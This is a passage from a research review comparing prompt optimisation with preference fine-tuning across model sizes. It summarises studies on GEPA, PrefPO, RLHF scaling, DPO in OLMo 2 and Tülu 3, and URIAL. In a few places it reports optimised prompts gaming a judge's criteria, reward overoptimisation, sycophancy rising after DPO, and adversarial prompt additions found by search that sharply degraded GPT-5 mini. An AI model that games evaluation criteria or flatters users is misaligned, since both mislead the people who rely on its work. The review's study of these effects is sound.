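Khan thinks the rules kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 read questions too literally. For example, GPT-5 with the rules took "two times older" to mean three times the age. His explanation is plausible, but some of his examples are faulty. In one, the question states a rule that doesn't produce the number sequence given, and in another, he counts a correct answer against the simple prompt. His identifier for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released that model, so it's unclear which version he tested.

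Advice on reasoning can still help a strong model with a task it usually fails. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 sliding-tile puzzles and no tools. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% with the rules alone, 22% with three worked solutions, and 30% with three examples of a systematic search. The same additions lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Llama 3.1 8B solved nothing under any prompt. GPT-5-Thinking's rise from 4 puzzles to 15 is unlikely to be chance, but the other two models' scores fell by three puzzles at most, which could easily be chance.

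Most of these results fit the pattern that advice on reasoning helps when a model can do a task but doesn't yet do it reliably. The puzzles were too hard for Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5 has little room to improve on school arithmetic. As models improve, the advice would help on harder tasks instead, and the gain on GSM8K would disappear. Training a model to reason without being asked can also remove the gain. None of these later studies separates the two causes, because none changes only the model's size while holding the training method fixed.

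### Politeness, threats and personas

To test several popular prompting tricks, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each per prompt, far more repetition than is usual. Starting with "Please" or "I order you" made little difference overall, but single questions showed gaps of 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Someone who tries two wordings on a few questions could therefore find a large effect that disappears over the whole test.

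Removing the instruction on how to format the answer cut the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. It had no detectable effect on the share that either model answered correctly in most attempts.

A later report in the series, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tried threats and offers of money on five models. The prompts had no meaningful overall benefit, although a story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on engineering questions by nearly 10 points. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were experts in various fields. This did not reliably improve accuracy, even when the field matched the question. When it didn't match, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in about 10 of every 25 attempts, usually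 on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

The reports didn't run the same prompts on older models, so these null results can't show that prompting has become less effective, though they are sometimes read that way. The tricks may never have helped much. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Meincke says that personas matter less for factual work than people first assumed but are "still immensely useful" for changing the kind of response. That distinction matters here because people judge a chatbot's answers on tone and presentation as well as accuracy.

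### Prompts that supply missing information

A prompt should stay useful however large the model gets if it supplies a fact that training can't, such as that the person asking for a recipe is allergic to nuts. Instructions to reason are different, because training can teach a model to reason without being told to.

Suppose half of users want short answers and half want long ones, and their questions give no clue which. Without more information, a model of any size can satisfy only half of them on average. If the prompt states the preference and the model follows it with probability $f$, the gain is $f - 0.5$. A small model that complies 70% of the time would gain 0.2, and a larger one that complies 95% of the time would gain 0.45. By this argument, if larger models follow instructions better, the gain rises with size and then levels off.

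The gain could still shrink if a larger model infers the preference from the question's wording, or if a fact is public and appears in later models' training data, as the contents of a programming manual might. The argument is strongest for private facts, which is why it matters for profile prompts.

None of the studies discussed here measures how much different sizes of one model family gain from being given the same private facts. Brown and colleagues come closest. When the task was to remove stray symbols from words, each added example helped their larger models more, which suggests that larger models make better use of new information. But those were pretrained models from 2020, and the examples gave them a pattern to copy rather than private facts.

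More information doesn't always help, either. When a model failed a puzzle, Schepanowski and Ling gave it up to three more attempts, with different amounts of feedback. With the search examples in its prompt, GPT-5-Thinking did better as the feedback became more detailed, reaching 68% when told what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was, but with the ordinary worked solutions it did worse. A model could have worked out all of this feedback from the board, though, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of giving a model facts it can't know.

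### Letting a program search for the prompt

Some of the best evidence on what a good prompt contains comes from programs that write prompts automatically. One of these is GEPA, introduced by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It leaves the model's weights alone and improves the prompt by trial and error:

1. It starts with a simple prompt and scores it on a set of tasks reserved for choosing between prompts.
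2. It picks an existing prompt to improve and runs it on a few training tasks. It records the model's reasoning, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. It shows this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt.
4. It runs the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the reserved tasks.
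5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the prompt with the best average on the reserved tasks.

In step 2, GEPA chooses from several prompts, because always picking the one with the best average can leave the search stuck refining a single idea. It keeps any prompt that has the best score on at least one reserved task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on some. Suppose prompt A solves only task 1, B solves tasks 2 and 3, and C solves only task 2. GEPA drops C because B solves task 2 and also task 3. It then picks B twice as often as A, because B leads on two tasks and A on one. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the prompt with the best average.

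Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They also tested the prompts found with Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the gain in points over the simple starting prompt.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, prompts from Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | +20.0 | +31.0 | +27.7 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | +17.0 | +5.3 | +8.3 |
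| PUPA (delegating a task without revealing private data) | +11.0 | +15.9 | +11.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | +1.7 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | +4.7 | +10.0 | +3.3 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | +3.3 | +5.9 | +1.1 |
| Average | +9.6 | +12.2 | +9.0 |

The stronger model gained slightly more from prompting on average. Two models from different developers are not enough to establish a trend with size, but the result doesn't suggest that prompting helps less as models grow.

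The prompts that transferred well were mostly for tasks where the model is one part of a larger system. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt just told the model to turn a question and a summary into a search query. GEPA's version explained that a previous search had already used the original question, so the new query should look for documents the earlier search had missed. Even a very capable model would lack this information unless the prompt supplied it. On mathematics, where a prompt can offer little except advice on method, the transferred prompts added 3.3 and 1.1 points. This indirectly supports the idea that information keeps its value better than advice, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

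An experiment on programming a new AMD chip used prompts that carried technical facts. GPT-4o's programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity, even after up to ten rounds of corrections. Whenever a program failed during its search, GEPA looked up relevant passages in the technical manuals. A single prompt produced this way raised the average to 26.85%. However, GEPA was scored on the same tasks it searched on, and Agrawal and colleagues call the results early.

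What works in a prompt also seems to have changed. Agrawal and colleagues note that searching for good examples often beat searching for good instructions in earlier work. GEPA's instructions beat prompts from MIPROv2, which searches for both, on every benchmark with GPT-4.1 mini and on all six with Qwen3 8B, and GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to models having become better at following instructions.

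Even when good prompts help a newer model only a little, a bad prompt can still lower its performance a lot. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to the prompt that would lower GPT-5 mini's score on AIME-2025. Irrelevant trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, reduced it from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

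### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3 8B. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and trains it to favour those that score above the group's average. GEPA raised the average score across the six benchmarks by 9.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7. GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts per benchmark, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. GRPO did better only on AIME-2025, where it scored 38% and GEPA scored 32%.

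The comparison favours GEPA in two ways. GEPA used written feedback, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO was also limited to 24,000 attempts, which is few given that the paper cites training runs with hundreds of thousands. The result is good evidence that prompt search works better than GRPO when data is limited, but it doesn't show which method would do better with much more data.

The comparison also didn't test preference fine-tuning, because the rewards were task scores, such as whether an answer was correct, rather than people's preferences between replies. A language model can often tell from a failed search how to fix the prompt, but it may be much harder to tell why a person preferred one condolence letter to another. The comparison used only one model size, so it can't show whether prompt search improves relative to training as models grow.

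### Searching by preference

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses pairwise preferences to search for better prompts. It takes two prompts from a pool and has the model answer with each. A judge model compares the answers against written criteria, without seeing the prompts, and explains its choice. Another model uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The judge and the rewriter were both GPT-5, and the model being prompted was GPT-4o.

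On nine difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 71.3% without worked examples and 82.9% with examples and reasoning. PrefPO raised it to 87.5%, MIPROv2 to 87.3% and GEPA to 87.0%, differences too small to rank the three methods. A judge's preferences are less useful when the judge also finds the task hard. When the judge couldn't see the correct answers, PrefPO's average fell to 83.9%, and its accuracy on a task that involves working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 81.8% to 67.7%.

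PrefPO used no human preferences, so it shows only that comparisons can guide a prompt search. A prompt can also score well with the judge without doing what the user wanted. On instruction-following tasks, a separate model flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts for gaming the criteria, and 86% of those from TextGrad, another search method. One TextGrad prompt changed a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65, which makes the check easier to pass but isn't what the user asked for. The same model flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

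Bigger models may also help prompting by writing better prompts. Singhal and colleagues started with GPT-4o as both judge and rewriter. Upgrading the rewriter to GPT-5 improved results on the instruction-following tasks by 11.5%, while upgrading the judge improved them by 6.1%. A fixed model like GPT-4o could therefore gain more from prompting over time as newer models write its prompts.

### Combining prompt search with training

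Prompt search and weight training can be combined. Agrawal and colleagues define their problem as finding the best combination of prompts and weights. But GEPA changes only the prompts and GRPO changes only the weights, so their experiments don't show what the two would achieve together.

One way to combine prompting and fine-tuning is context distillation, which trains a prompt's effect into the model's weights. Ye and colleagues did this with an already optimised system prompt and got larger gains than from the prompt alone, though practice on the training questions may account for part of the difference.

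Training first and then searching for a prompt might work better for some tasks than the reverse. A prompt that suits a model before training may not suit it afterwards, particularly if it mainly contains advice that training has made unnecessary.

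## Does preference fine-tuning help more or less as models grow?

The published results conflict, partly because they use different measures. In human evaluations, the gain from preference fine-tuning stayed about the same from small models up to a 52B one. On mathematics, programming and science questions, larger models gained less from RLHF. Among open-weight families trained with DPO, the average gain rises with size in OLMo 2 and falls in Tülu 3. Few of these studies keep the training data and settings the same across sizes, and changing them at a single model size can affect the gain about as much as changing the size does.

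### Benchmark scores and human choices

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters. To find out whether RLHF damages a model's existing abilities, they averaged accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average and raised the average of the 13B and 52B models. When the prompt included examples, the two large models scored about the same as they had before RLHF.

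The controls were pretrained models, which may explain the difference between the two kinds of prompt. A pretrained model must infer that it should answer a question. Worked examples make this clear, and RLHF probably teaches the same thing, so a model given examples has less to gain from RLHF.

Crowdworkers also compared the models' answers directly. The baseline was stronger than a plain pretrained model, because Bai and colleagues had used context distillation to train the effect of a prompt into its weights. RLHF's lead over this baseline in Elo ratings stayed about the same as model size increased. Elo is a log-odds scale, so a ceiling can't have produced this result. These ratings are also rare evidence on how preference fine-tuning compares with something close to prompting at several sizes, though only for one fixed prompt.

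Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, which complicates the comparison across sizes. Answers from much smaller models looked unlike anything the reward model had seen, and the smaller models were harder to train stably. With data from models of their own size, they might have gained more from RLHF, and its lead would then shrink as models grow. Their benchmark scores might also have dropped less.

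Bai and colleagues found that, for much of each training run, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. They explain this with a series expansion, in which a small change to the model increases reward in proportion to the change and divergence in proportion to its square. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes four times the divergence. When models of different sizes trained against the same reward model, their plots of reward against the square root of divergence were roughly parallel, so a given divergence produced about the same gain in reward at each size. If that held exactly, one could predict a large model's result from its starting score and a small model's training curve.

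### Larger models against the same reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found instead that a larger language model gained less. They needed more human judgments than they could afford, so they used a 6B reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2B and a 6B language model against one of the small reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

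One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score changes as

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. At first the better answers raise the gold score. As selection gets stricter, it increasingly favours answers that only look good to the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

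The 6B model's gold score rose less from start to peak than the 1.2B model's did, with both a 12M and a 3B reward model. The larger model seems to have had less left to gain. It doesn't seem to have exploited the reward model's mistakes more, since the two models peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between the 12M reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. This evidence is thin because it covers only two model sizes, and the gold model was no larger than the bigger of them.

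In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of model sizes, at about 9B, 32B and 200B parameters. They averaged the gain from RLHF over MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science). With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4 points at 9B to 1.9 points at 200B.

A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain the 200B model's smaller gain. The 9B model averaged 32.3% on the three benchmarks before RLHF, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200B model would have had to start at about 71% for its gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, and at about 88% for the two gains to be equal in log-odds. Both figures seem too high for a 2024 model on these tests.

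The fixed reward model is a more plausible explanation, since a 32B reward model is large next to a 9B model and small next to a 200B one. With the 9B model and four sampled answers per question, replacing a 9B reward model with the 32B one raised the average gain on these benchmarks from about 2.8 points to about 4.5. But Hou and colleagues also tried a 200B reward model, as large as the largest model they trained, and the gain still fell as the trained model grew, so the reward model's size can't be the whole explanation.

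Inaccurate reward models might explain why larger models gain less from preference fine-tuning. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model add noise to training. Bai and colleagues had found that their reward models were less accurate at choosing between two answers when both were good. A larger model writes more good answers from the start, so even a large reward model has to make these harder choices more often. If this is right, better feedback on hard cases would restore some of the lost gain.

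These results mainly measure correctness. Hou and colleagues trained their reward models partly on whether answers to mathematics and programming problems were right, and the benchmarks that showed the decline all test problem-solving. On AlignBench, which measures the general quality of a model's replies, the 9B model did better with the 9B reward model than with the 32B one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference data. The decline on mathematics and code is therefore weak evidence of how people's ratings would change.

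### Before and after DPO in open-weight families

Some developers publish scores after each stage of training, which lets us isolate the effect of the preference stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives these scores for four sizes of OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives them for three models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. In both papers, the control is the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Both projects then applied DPO to preference pairs that included answers from their own models.

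The table gives averages over ten tests. For Tülu 3, these are the tests used for all three sizes, because the published 405B average leaves out two that were used for the smaller models. Gains are calculated before rounding.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 | Gain on the other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.9 | 40.6 | +3.7 | +7.1 | +3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 | 55.9 | +4.5 | +17.7 | +3.0 |
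| OLMo 2 13B | 56.6 | 62.0 | +5.4 | +26.8 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61.7 | 68.8 | +7.1 | +27.2 | +4.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 61.9 | 65.7 | +3.9 | +21.1 | +2.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 73.8 | 77.2 | +3.4 | +23.3 | +1.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | +2.2 | +19.4 | +0.3 |

OLMo 2's average gain from DPO nearly doubles between 1B and 32B, but much of the rise comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model judge. On that benchmark, DPO raised the 1B model's win rate from 2.4% to 9.5% and the 32B model's from 16.9% to 44.1%. In log-odds, the gains at the four sizes are 1.45, 1.23, 1.56 and 1.36, with no trend. The 1B model's gain looks small in percentage points because its win rate started near zero, a floor effect that is the reverse of the ceiling problem.

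On the other nine tests, OLMo 2's gain was flat up to 13B and rose only at 32B. The developers had also filtered the 32B model's preference data, using majority votes to remove wrong answers to synthetic mathematics questions. That may be why it gained 10.9 points on MATH, compared with 5.7 at 13B. The OLMo 2 figures are decent evidence that the gain from DPO doesn't shrink between 1B and 32B, and weaker evidence that it grows.

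Tülu 3's gain from DPO shrinks with model size on either scale. On AlpacaEval 2, it falls in log-odds from 1.27 at 8B to 1.01 at 70B and 0.82 at 405B, and on the other tests it almost disappears. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since the 405B model already solved 93.6% of GSM8K before DPO. But the model clearly had room to improve on MATH. DPO lowered its score there from 63.4% to 59.9%, and the next training stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, raised it to 67.3%.

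The largest Tülu model may have gained little because its training was less well tuned. Lambert and colleagues lowered the learning rate for larger models and could do only limited tuning at 405B. Developers often tune their largest models less than their smaller ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) developed its recipe on models of 7B or smaller and then quickly applied it to the 32B model, though it tried several learning rates at that size. A recipe designed for small models can lead to an underestimate of how much a large model could gain. But in OLMo 2, the 32B model gained the most, even though its recipe was very similar to the one for the 7B and 13B models, which are the paper's main focus.

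Changing the preference data can affect the gain from preference fine-tuning almost as much as changing the model's size. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a 1.5B instruct model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family on six preference datasets. The model's average gain over seven benchmarks ranged from 0.15 to 3.18 points, depending on the dataset. That range is almost as wide as the 3.4-point difference between the gains of the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models. The best dataset was the mix made for OLMo 2 1B, while each of the other five took all its answers from just two models, one stronger than the other.

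The effects of faulty settings can also be mistaken for effects of the method. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it was after supervised fine-tuning. The cause was a mechanism for spreading tokens evenly across the experts, which the developers had set up for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. During DPO, the model's top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on, but only 5% with it off. With it off, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

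Average scores can also hide losses. DPO lowered the safety score of all seven models in the table by 0.9 to 5.9 points, with no clear relation to size. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with its user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The rate was higher when the training data paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's than when a GPT judge chose the preferred answer.

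### The same loss functions at four sizes

Li's study of about 240 training runs comes closer to holding the training recipe fixed. It used Qwen 2.5 instruct models with the same code and optimiser, and varied the loss function. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K problems, so the gains reflect improvement in giving correct, well-formatted mathematics answers, which may differ from what people prefer. In the table, IPO and KTO are variants of DPO, and the scores are percentages under strict scoring.

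| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

As model size increases from 1.5B to 7B, DPO's gain here shrinks from 17.9 to 8.0 percentage points but grows from 26% to 33% as a share of the control's errors. Supervised fine-tuning, which used the dataset's worked solutions, gains almost nothing at 7B on either measure. A 7B model that already solves three-quarters of the problems may have had little to learn from copying those solutions. Preference pairs built from the model's own attempts can still teach it which of its approaches lead to right answers.

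The 3B results in Li's study are not much use for judging a trend, because the control mostly failed on format. DPO raised the strict score at that size but cut the lenient score from 62.9% to 42.9%. From 3B to 7B, the score with DPO rises by about 68 points, which Li attributes to scale, but the control's score also rises by 65. DPO's gain over the control, with LoRA at both sizes, grows only from 5.3 points to 8.0.

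Li's most striking result is that SimPO was the worst preference method at 1.5B and the best at 7B. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token in the two answers and requires the chosen one to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. There is no reference model, so nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. To reach the margin, the chosen answer would need an average lead of 5 in log-probability, which makes each of its tokens about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Few pairs will ever get there, so the loss goes on pushing almost as hard as it did at the start. That may be why SimPO did worse than the other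 methods on the smaller models, though it had the same settings at 7B.

Much of SimPO's success at 7B comes from formatting. Under lenient scoring, DPO leads with 85.0%, followed by IPO with 83.1%, KTO with 82.5% and SimPO with 81.0%. Under strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points, which is less than the difference between two runs of DPO at 3B. Li fixed the fault that had made supposedly separate runs identical at 1.5B and 3B, but the repeated 7B runs still have identical scores, so they don't show how much scores vary by chance.

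LoRA was used only at 7B, and the test prompts also differed by size. They included no worked examples for the 0.5B models and eight for the 1.5B and 7B models.

Li's finding that none of 19 variants significantly improves on DPO comes only from the 1.5B model, where SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points. At 7B, SimPO overtook DPO under strict scoring, so the choice of variant may still matter for larger models.

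Li also tested whether DPO reduced general ability, as preference fine-tuning had in Bai and colleagues' small models. The average score on three tests of science and common sense changed by −0.06 points at 1.5B and −0.21 at 7B, so preference fine-tuning doesn't always make small models lose general ability. However, Li's training was short and covered only school mathematics, while Bai and colleagues were turning pretrained models into general assistants.

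*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tested DPO at the bottom of the size range, training the 124M version of GPT-2 to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. Supervised fine-tuning reached 89.87% accuracy, and adding DPO raised it to 90.05%. With LoRA, DPO raised accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%. Each setting had only one run, so the differences may be due to chance.

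DPO had little to add on this task because the chosen answer in each pair was the correct label and the rejected one was the wrong label, which is the same information supervised fine-tuning had already used. DPO alone reached 89.46%. The tiny gain from adding DPO may therefore be due to the kind of task, and it is weak evidence about whether a 124M model can learn from people's choices between longer answers.

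### Why DPO and RLHF may depend on size differently

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO can suffer more than RLHF when a model is too small to represent the behaviour people prefer. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that only the models' capacity matters. If both the language model and the reward model have enough capacity, DPO and RLHF reach the same result. If only the language model lacks capacity, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better.

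A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose there are three possible answers to a medical question:

- A is detailed and correct, with a reward of 1.
- B is detailed but contains a dangerous mistake, with a reward of −5.
- C is short and safe, with a reward of 0.

The reference model gives each answer a probability of one-third, and $\beta$ is 1. A small model can't distinguish A from B, so it has to give them the same probability.

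Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer detailed answer A to short answer C 73% of the time, and detailed answer B to C 0.7% of the time. DPO has to fit both figures with a single number, so it behaves as if a detailed answer beats the short one 37% of the time, and the trained model gives B a probability of 27%. RLHF uses the rewards themselves, which average −2 for the detailed answers, and gives B a probability of 11%. Both methods are meant to maximise reward minus the KL penalty, on which RLHF scores −0.86 and DPO −1.11.

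The difference arises because people's choices are a poor measure of how bad a very bad answer is. Once people reject B almost every time, making B worse hardly changes the data that DPO fits, but it lowers the reward. A model large enough to distinguish A from B would reach the same result with either method.

RLHF loses its advantage over DPO when the language model is strong enough but the reward model is too weak. DPO then does at least as well, because it trains directly on people's choices without a reward model. If both models are too weak, either method can do better.

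Shi and colleagues also argue that, for a given size, learning preferences is harder for a language model trained with DPO than for a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas a language model writes one token at a time and so has to represent, at every token, how good the possible continuations are likely to be. This may be why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the language model they train with it.

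They tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774M parameters, using a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. RLHF did better than DPO when they weakened the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. Both results match the theory, but freezing layers in one model is only an indirect way to compare models of different sizes.

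If the reward model stays fixed while the language model grows, the theory suggests that DPO should improve relative to RLHF. The shrinking RLHF gains in Hou and colleagues' study and the steady or rising DPO gains in OLMo 2 fit that pattern. But Tülu 3 also used DPO, and its gains shrank. The three projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether the theory is right, and the theory concerns which method does better at a given capacity, not how large either gain should be.

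Limited data can also favour RLHF, even when both models have enough capacity. Shi and colleagues built a two-token task in which only $k$ of a model's $d$ internal features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. They cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in practice. For a model with 4,096 features, DPO would then need about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons as the reward model, ignoring the constants in both formulas. Larger models usually have more features, so on this account they would need more preference data to get the full benefit of DPO.

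## Which does better when both are tried on the same models?

On pretrained models, preference fine-tuning usually did better than prompting. With Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models, a good prompt did about as well as fine-tuning at 70B, but the same prompt did much worse than fine-tuning on Llama 3. On instruct models, which can already follow a prompt, preference-trained methods beat prompting at 2B but lost to it from 9B to 27B in tests where an answer had to bring in a given topic. By 2026, newer training methods had overtaken prompting on some of the larger models too. Most of these studies used models as judges, so they are weak evidence about what people prefer.

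### Two early comparisons

Askell and colleagues tested their prompt of fourteen example conversations, about 4,600 words long, on pretrained models from 13M to 52B parameters. They wrote about 200 test items on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behavior. Each item had a better and a worse reply, and a model's score was how often it favored the better one. The prompt raised scores, and larger models gained more. Larger prompted models did better even on the items about harm, although none of the fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request.

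Other measures followed a similar pattern. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. When the models were given toxic text to continue, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models, most clearly in those of about 12B parameters or more. On two Python programming tests, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores and raised those of the 13B and 52B models.

Contractors also made about 6,000 comparisons between prompted models. Ratings rose steadily from 197M to 13B and barely changed from 13B to 52B. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were equally good, and suspect that contractors with little training and a reason to work fast couldn't tell them apart. The contractors never saw an unprompted model, because it would very likely have strayed from the conversation format. The ratings therefore don't measure how much people valued the prompt.

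The prompt's closest competitor in that study was a distilled version of the same prompt, which is still a form of prompting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT models of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, which were fine-tuned on human preferences. Contractors judged the models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. At 175B, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4 points).

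The prompt therefore closed only part of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two figures imply that prompted GPT-3 would beat plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time. In log-odds, prompting gained 0.84 and training gained 1.73, so prompting achieved roughly half as much. The contractors even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger, with or without the few-shot prompt.

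Neither the choice of judges nor the source of the requests seems to explain InstructGPT's win. Many of the judges had also supplied the training data, but contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Customers had written the requests for an earlier InstructGPT model and might have phrased them differently for GPT-3, but OpenAI reports that InstructGPT also won on requests that customers had sent to GPT-3.

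InstructGPT's lead over prompting comes from both supervised and preference training. The preference stage clearly contributed, since InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with a baseline that had only supervised training. The few-shot prompt also had to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and almost nobody now uses a prompt for that.

### A few examples in place of training

Some researchers still study prompts of this kind, because they show how much of an assistant's behavior a pretrained model can produce without further training. This approach is usually called in-context alignment. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring what training had changed. They had the 7B Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained with RLHF, answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the pretrained model the same preceding text and checked how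 highly it ranked the chat model's choice. The pretrained model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that such training is largely superficial, but the percentages may make it look more superficial than it is. The pretrained model was always given the chat model's preceding words, and a few words can determine how an answer continues. After "Thank you for asking! The", a pretrained model will go on to answer the question, but it would rarely have started that way. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, enough to turn a refusal into compliance or a list of questions into an answer.

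Their prompt, URIAL, is meant to supply those missing tokens. It has a system prompt and three examples, 1,011 tokens in all. The example answers open by engaging with the question, give the details in a numbered list and close with a friendly summary. A model judge scored answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The control in this table is the pretrained model with a bare template that marks where the question ends and the answer begins.

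| Model | Control | URIAL | Developer's trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised only) |

For Llama 2, RLHF scores 0.14 higher than the prompt at 7B, but the prompt scores 0.07 higher at 70B. The judge's bias toward long answers can't explain the prompt's win at 70B, because the chat model's answers averaged 258 words and the prompted model's averaged 171. But these scores are close to the top of the scale, where GPT-4 itself gets about 4.8, and the judge's criteria include engagement and depth, which URIAL's examples were written to display. The Mistral result isn't evidence about preference fine-tuning, because Mistral's instruct version had only supervised training.

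In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench. This test has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a model scores each reply out of 10.

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, instruct | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
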